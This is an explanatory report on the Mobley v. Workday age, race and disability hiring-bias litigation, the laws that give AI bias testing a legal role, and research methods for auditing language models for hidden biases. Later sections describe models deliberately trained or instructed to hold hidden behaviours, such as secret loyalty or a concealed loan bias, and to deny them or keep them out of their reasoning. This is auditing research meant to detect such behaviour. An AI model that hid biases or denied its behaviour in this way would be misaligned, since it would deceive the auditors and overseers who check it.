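In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action under the ADEA. People must opt in to a collective action, whereas a usual class action includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the standard for this first step is low. Mobley had to allege a unified policy, and the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" was enough. Workday objected that the collective might include hundreds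 of millions of people. Lin replied, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (quoted in HR Dive).

Three more plaintiffs later joined as named parties, and the suit now also alleges sex discrimination. Several rulings in 2026 turned on details that differ by attribute:

- In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that they can't, so an age gap that supports a federal claim in California may not support one in Florida. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends.
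- Also in March, Lin dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains that the complaint had not alleged that the tools could detect these conditions.
- On 22 June, Lin reinstated that claim because the new complaint said how detection might work, through signs such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery.
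- The June ruling also let the plaintiffs sue under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act even if they live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

An ordinary audit would be very unlikely to find the bias alleged in the reinstated disability claim. Few applicants tell an employer that they have had cancer, so an auditor couldn't group them by cancer history. A paired test would detect the bias only if someone thought to vary medical leave.

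The June ruling also dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it, because their earlier race claims concerned only Black applicants. A claim about race may therefore not cover every racial group.

### The November 2026 motions

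In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings and cites a Reuters report on them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If the court breaks up the collective, the people who joined would have to pursue their age claims separately. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that employers typically make this kind of motion after the parties have exchanged evidence, and that the court then examines the collective more strictly.

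Workday mainly argues that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI features ever scored them. Employers choose whether to switch the features on. Workday also says that its three disputed features came from two companies that trained them on different data, so there is no single tool to judge.

Another argument is that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens any inference from the rejections alone. But the people who made the declarations joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their experiences would look alike whether or not the features were biased. A better test would be whether the gap in selection rates between older and younger applicants is wider at employers that enabled the features than at those that didn't.

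Nobody currently seems able to run that test. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained do not include it. Without age data, auditors cannot check for age bias, and an age claim is harder to prove.

### Bias tests the plaintiffs can't see

Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the test data, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a published fact sheet, but Beeler held that referring to their existence outside the case did not waive the privilege.

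Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday has no right to obtain on demand. But she ordered Workday to produce demographic reports about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its hiring.

Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests for the same reason. The advice has some merit, because a company that expects its results to appear in a lawsuit may prefer not to test. But it also keeps outsiders from learning which attributes the company tested or what it found. The protection has a drawback for the company too, since Workday would probably have to disclose the tests behind any good results it wanted to rely on in court.

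### How much does testing count?

Some newer rules give testing a defined legal role, but none of the four in the table treats a clean result on one attribute as a defence to a claim about another.

| Rule | Attributes covered | Role of testing |
|---|---|---|
| California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025 | Everything in the state's employment-discrimination law, including race, sex, age, disability and combinations of these | Evidence for the employer; a lack of testing can count against it |
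| Connecticut's SB 5 (2026) | Everything in the state's employment-discrimination law, including race, sex, age and disability | Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider it |
| Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026 | Everything in the state's Human Rights Act, including race, sex, age and disability | No special role |
| EU AI Act | Grounds protected by EU discrimination law, including sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation | A duty for providers, not a defence |

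California's rules come closest to answering this question. Under them, courts are to consider the quality, recency and *scope* of an employer's anti-bias testing, along with the results and what the employer did about them. A careful audit of race and sex might help an employer a good deal in a race case but very little in an age case. It could even hurt in the age case if it showed that the employer knew how to test for bias and left age out.

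In Connecticut, an employer can't defend itself by saying that a tool made the decision. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that this provision took effect in October 2026 and that the duty to notify applicants takes effect a year later. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that New York City's law requires bias audits but Connecticut's doesn't. A Connecticut employer can therefore skip testing without violating the law, though it would have less evidence to offer in court.

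In Illinois, whether an employer violates the law depends only on whether its AI has the effect of discriminating, not on what tests the employer ran beforehand. The law also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. Zip codes are the best-known proxy, but the ban doesn't cover others, such as colleges, hobbies or career breaks. Cunningham and Witt report that the state has postponed the detailed rules on notifying workers.

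Colorado's 2024 AI act would have given testing more weight than any of these. An employer that met the act's requirements, which included assessing the tool for algorithmic discrimination, would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The state postponed the act and then, as Mills reports, replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. The presumption may not have carried over to the new law.

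The EU AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent those biases. The act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. American auditors often lack such data. The duties on providers were to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

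A stronger reward, such as immunity for any company that passes an audit, would encourage more companies to test and publish. But a company could choose to audit only the attributes on which it expected to pass, and people with claims about other attributes would lose their legal remedy. California's approach avoids this by making the value of a test depend on what it covered.

### Federal policy on disparate impact

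The federal government is withdrawing its support for disparate impact, the doctrine on which Mobley's federal claims depend. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in the case but now plans to rescind its guidelines. HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* notes that private suits like Mobley's can continue.

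The order objects that the doctrine comes close to presuming discrimination from unequal outcomes and so pushes employers to decide by race, which the Office of Legal Counsel also argues. Audits give this argument some force, because the easiest way to raise a ratio that has fallen below 0.8 by chance is to adjust scores by group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion test because White candidates had done better. The city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact, and it had none. But the Court said an employer may consider how to make a test fair *before* giving it, which suggests that the safest time to audit and correct a model is before using it on real applicants.

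Defenders of the doctrine reply that employers can still justify a practice that the job requires. *Teal* also weakens the incentive for quotas, because a balanced final result doesn't protect an employer from a claim about an earlier step. The defenders' best argument is that a law covering only intentional discrimination would provide no remedy for most biases in learned systems and would leave Mobley without a federal claim.

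## Can an audit find biases nobody thought to list?

An applicant can sue over a bias that no auditor tested for, such as the alleged bias against people with a pattern of medical leave. To find such biases, researchers have begun using language models to suggest what to test for.

### A language model proposes the attributes

Arcuschin and colleagues, whose results on Spanish and religion appeared earlier, built an automated audit of this kind. It looks for hidden biases, meaning attributes that change a model's decisions but that the model doesn't give as reasons. The audit has six steps:

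1. A program converts each application into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar ones. The researchers take three from each cluster, 30 in all.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 and lists attributes that might sway a biased reader. It doesn't see the audited model's decisions. For each attribute, it also writes instructions for making the attribute more or less prominent.
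3. A second language model follows those instructions to write two versions of each application. A third discards attributes whose versions differ in other ways too.
4. The audited model decides on the original applications and explains its reasoning. The researchers drop any attribute it gives as a reason in more than 30 percent of its answers. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count.
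5. The audited model decides on the paired versions, starting with about 200 pairs and roughly doubling the number at each stage. The researchers apply McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes. They stop early if the evidence is already overwhelming, or if an attribute has almost no chance of becoming significant.
6. At each stage, another language model reads the reasoning in pairs where the two decisions differed. The researchers drop the attribute if more than 30 percent of these answers cite it.

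Suppose the attribute is fluency in Spanish, and the auditor has tested 200 pairs of résumés. Adding Spanish turned a rejection into an interview in 13 pairs and did the opposite in 3, a net effect of 10/200, or 5 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only these 16 pairs, which would split like coin tosses if Spanish made no difference. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 is

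2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560) / 2¹⁶ = 0.021

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in 16 tosses, and we multiply by 2 to include the ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 tails.

A p-value of 0.021 would be significant in a single test. But if the auditor is testing 80 attributes, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, so this result is not significant. If 800 pairs gave a split of 52 to 12, the net effect would still be 5 points, but the p-value would be less than one in a million.

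### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues used this audit to test seven models from 2025 on loan approvals, university admissions and hiring for a software job at Meta. The table shows the main hidden biases.

| Task | Favoured applicants | Models affected | Effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
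| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | People who write correct English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | People who write formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

The hiring résumés came from Karvonen and Marks, who had already tested for gender and race gaps and found both. The automated search also found both, without anyone specifying those attributes. The whole study cost about $5,000 in model fees, or $97 for each of the 52 effects it reported.

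The effects of English and formal tone are more interesting for an auditor, because neither is on the usual list of protected attributes. In one pair, an applicant with a credit score of 743 wanted $73,937 for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B rejected the loan when the applicant wrote casually ("I've been pretty good about handling my money"), calling the purpose a "significant red flag", but approved it when the applicant wrote formally. Its reasoning didn't mention the tone in either case. A preference like this could easily disadvantage immigrants or people with less schooling.

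Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline cases. This strictness is a good reason to think there are more biases than they found, but not to think the reported ones are larger than estimated. An effect is more likely to pass a strict test if its estimate is too high by chance, so some of the true effects may be smaller than reported.

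### Do the new biases recur?

The researchers tested the three less familiar attributes on the tasks where the search had not reported them. None turned out to be a hidden bias there, for several reasons.

Formal tone changed hiring decisions by −1.3 points, which was not significant. Spanish changed loan approvals by −0.5 points, but that test used Gemma 3 12B, while the original effect was found in QwQ-32B. In admissions, the estimated effect of Spanish was 4.8 points, larger than the original 4.0 but not significantly different from zero (p = 0.19). The admissions test therefore did not confirm the effect, but it also gave little reason to think the effect was absent.

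English proficiency had by far the largest effect, raising the interview rate by 21.5 points in hiring. The search excluded it because the model cited it as a reason in 79 percent of its responses. In admissions, the search dropped both English proficiency and formal tone before testing because the model cited them openly.

A bias can therefore be hidden in one task and obvious in another. Finding no bias in a model's loan decisions doesn't show that the model will ignore the same attributes when assessing résumés.

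In a separate experiment to investigate the Spanish effect, researchers added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0 points. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests the models were responding partly to an ethnic association rather than to language skills in general, but none of the effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

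### How much does the search miss?

Arcuschin and colleagues tested this by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 attributes, they instructed the model to always approve loans for applicants on one side of the attribute, reject those on the other, and not reveal this in its reasoning. They tried both directions, which made 40 hidden biases. The search found 34 of them (85 percent) and got the direction right every time. In the six it missed, the effect was significant, but the model that checks the reasoning misclassified Gemma's reasoning as citing the attribute.

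The 85 percent figure is probably too high for natural biases. An instruction to always approve or reject should produce a far larger effect than the 3 or 4 points typical of the real findings. All 20 attributes also came from the search's own list of proposals, so the experiment measured how well the audit detects a bias once o3 has proposed the attribute, but not how often o3 proposes the right one.

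The second problem may be more serious. If an attribute doesn't appear in the 30 sampled applications, or o3 doesn't rate it as important, nobody tests it. People can add suggestions, and a newer model might generate more, but neither can show that the list is complete.

Small effects are also easy to miss. With 1,600 pairs and decisions that differ in a fifth of them, a typical corrected test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points, which is larger than the 3.4-point average the study reported. Without the correction, the same sample could detect an effect of 3.1 points equally reliably, but with many more false alarms.

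Whether the search finds a bias depends partly on chance. In five runs on loan decisions by Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time, biases on English and formal tone four times, and an ethnicity bias only twice. If each run has a 40 percent chance of finding a particular bias, five runs will all miss it about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). More runs would make a miss less likely, but they don't help with an attribute that o3 never proposes.

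The search also deliberately leaves out biases that a model states openly. In one hiring test, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, but the search excluded this bias because the model gave location as a reason. That preference may be sensible, but the search would also exclude a racial preference that the model stated. In admissions, the search found no hidden biases in Grok 4.1 Fast, but it had excluded 69 of the 79 attributes because the model cited them in its ordinary answers. Grok sometimes cited "diversity value" as a point in an applicant's favour. It could therefore still have large admissions biases that it states openly. An employer worried about discrimination would want to know about both stated and hidden biases.

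### Searching for situations

Other open-ended audits choose the groups in advance and search for situations in which a model treats them differently. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, used a search modelled on evolution. A language model writes questions with a slot for sex, race or religion, such as a request from a "{male/female} co-founder" for an email proposing how to split a company's shares. The audited model answers each version three times. Another model then scores the answers from 1 to 5 for bias, for how relevant the attribute is to the question, and for how openly the answers acknowledge the bias. Refusal is scored from 0 to 1. The four scores combine into one:

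fitness = bias × (6 − relevance)/5 × (6 − acknowledgement)/5 × (1 − refusal/2)

A question's fitness is 4 if the answers have a bias score of 4, the attribute is irrelevant (scored 1), and the model neither acknowledges the bias (1) nor refuses (0). If the answers discuss the bias fully (5), the fitness falls to 0.8. The search keeps the questions with high fitness, rewrites others, and explores more topics in the areas where it has found bias.

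The researchers ran this on six smaller models and removed poor questions by hand, which left 407 questions to put to nine larger models. More than 65 percent of the questions about sex produced a biased answer from at least one model. Grok 4, for example, proposed a 40 percent share and final decision-making authority for a co-founder when he was male, but an equal three-way split when she was female. The models' average bias scores were low, between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5, even though the search had selected questions likely to provoke bias. Replacing words such as "female" with typical names reduced the average fitness by about 40 percent, so an auditor using only names would have seen less bias in the same situations.

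Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for bias in everyday activities. They took 268 activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write scenarios that each offered two reasonable choices. The same model then played characters from groups that differed in race, gender identity or politics, with 20 characters per group, and made the choice for each character.

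This produced 506 scenarios with a significant difference between groups. Some patterns recurred across unrelated activities. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, for instance by walking to a quieter restroom farther away. Only 25 percent of very conservative characters filled in the census online, while every character with other politics did.

These 506 cases don't show how common such biases are, because GPT-5.4 could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no significant difference, and the researchers did not correct for the extra attempts. With four chances at the 5 percent level, an activity with no real effect would produce a false alarm up to 18.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). But when the researchers repeated 306 of the scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices followed a similar order in 93 and 94 percent of them, respectively. Most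 of the cases therefore don't seem to be just noise, but the repeat used the same characters, so any quirks in how GPT-5.4 wrote them would carry over.

The researchers also asked 500 people which cases most needed review. They gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where every character in a group made the same choice. They were less reliable at recognising stereotypes. Some dismissed a difference because they thought it was true to life; one wrote that men are "normally more handsoff" with children. They gave the lowest priority to cases about gender identity, even though some of these showed extreme differences. Asking the public can add concerns that experts overlook, but people may leave out a bias because they share it.

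### Searching for wording

A model can also treat groups differently in ways that don't show up in yes-or-no decisions. In *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) compared the language of stories about disabled and non-disabled people. They gave Llama 3.3 70B pairs of prompts in Spanish. In one pair, Ana has a work meeting and is either blind or wears glasses.

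They grouped phrases that contain the same basic words and scored each group of phrases by how much more often it appeared in one set of stories:

score = log(share of phrases in the disability stories / share in the other stories)

A score of zero means a phrase is equally common in both sets of stories. If a phrase makes up 30 of every 100,000 phrases in the disability stories and 10 of every 100,000 in the others, its score is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. The method removes expected words such as "cane" and adds up the scores in each short passage. Experts then judge whether the highest-scoring passages are harmful.

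Phrases about becoming "an inspiration" scored 1.57, and "anyone can overcome" scored 3.38. Phrases about sharing laughs scored −0.97, so they were more common in stories about people without disabilities. Nobody had to list inspiration as a form of bias beforehand. The same method could help audit the written assessments a hiring model produces, where a patronising description might influence a recruiter even if the candidate's score is fair.

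The evidence so far is preliminary. The researchers kept phrases that scored at least 0.5 in either direction, but dividing the stories at random produced scores with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If those random scores follow a bell curve, about a third of phrases would pass by chance. The paper illustrates the method with two passages and doesn't report a systematic review by experts. An auditor still has to choose which groups to compare.

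### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal activity might reveal a bias nobody had guessed, but some methods can't do this because someone must first choose a concept to test. For example, *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trains a classifier to find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a chosen concept, then measures how sensitive a speaking-test system is to that pattern.

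Sparse autoencoders can be used without listing biases in advance. They break a model's activity into many separate features, which researchers label afterwards by reading the text that activates them. An auditor could then look for features that seem out of place in a hiring decision.

In practice, these tools have not yet helped much. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. They then had a second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each version and make ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best tool, which used another model to generate many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Sparse autoencoders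 helped little. One method that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent.

Most of these behaviours are not biases against groups. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) ran a closer test by planting three medical biases in a smaller Llama model. The biased versions diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treated young patients more aggressively, or gave Asian patients lower doses. An investigating model saw ten biased answers from each version, then asked its own questions. It identified the race bias best and the age bias worst. Tools that used internal activity improved its results on race, but the honesty method worsened its results on age.

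Without those tools, the investigator was most successful with versions whose written reasoning openly used the patient's race, sex or age (rank correlation 0.79). This is discouraging for finding hidden biases, because openly stated ones are the easiest to find by other means. The investigator also started with ten biased answers, which made its task easier than a real audit, where the auditor doesn't know which answers to look at.

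### Can a search show that there is no bias?

A positive result is much easier to interpret than a negative one. Barach notes that when a single-decision audit flags a case, the altered application proves that the decision changes. But the audit can't guarantee that it has found every bias, because it can't detect the influence of a proxy that nobody has given it. An open-ended search can likewise find strong evidence of a problem in a single biased pair, but it reveals little about attributes that didn't vary, even if thousands of pairs are clean.

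An auditor can support a claim that a model has no bias on a named attribute by stating how small an effect the test could have found. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this for five recent models, varying only applicants' names. They planted disparities of known size in rankings of patients. A planted gap of 0.50 positions produced a measured gap of 0.48, but the result for a gap of 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also set a limit of 0.067 positions in advance, based on a gap reported in earlier research on charitable aid, and tested whether they could rule out a penalty that large. In hiring, after enlarging the sample, they could rule out a penalty above 0.052 positions. In lending and medical triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 respectively, so a gap of 0.067 remained possible.

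An open-ended search can't offer such a limit for every attribute at once, because nobody has a complete list of attributes. Planted biases offer a way to estimate what it missed. If a search finds a share s of the planted biases and also finds k natural ones, a rough estimate of the total number of natural biases is

k / s

With s = 0.6 and k = 6, the estimated total is ten biases, so about four remain undiscovered. This assumes that natural biases are as easy to find as planted ones.

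The same idea shows how much a clean search is worth. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has one hidden bias. The search would catch it 85 percent of the time if the proposing model thought of it, and never raises a false alarm. If the proposing model always thinks of the right attribute, the chance that a bias remains after a clean search is

(0.5 × 0.15) / (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5) = 13 percent

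If the search includes the right attribute only half the time, it catches 42.5 percent of biases, and the chance that one remains is 37 percent. Arcuschin and colleagues' tests with planted biases measure how often the search detects a bias once it includes the right attribute, but not how often it includes that attribute, so an auditor can't use them to tell whether these figures are close to the truth.

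A better test would have someone outside the audit choose the biases and keep them secret. The biases would need to be realistically small and vary in size, so that the auditor could report separate detection rates for effects of, say, 2, 5 and 10 points. Whoever plants the biases would also have to confirm that each one works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were meant to have. An audit that found 6 of 13 planted biases would appear to have a detection rate of 46 percent, but if only 7 of the 13 had worked, and the 6 were among them, the true rate would be 86 percent.

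Even a carefully planted bias may not resemble one that a model acquires from ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found that how a bias was planted affected how easily an investigator could discover it, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states that it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviours transfers to natural ones. Auditors could therefore also check whether a search rediscovers natural biases that other researchers have documented. Arcuschin and colleagues' search passed this test for gender and race, but those are the first attributes that most people and most language models would suggest. Testing whether a search finds the preference for machine-written résumés without a hint would be more informative.
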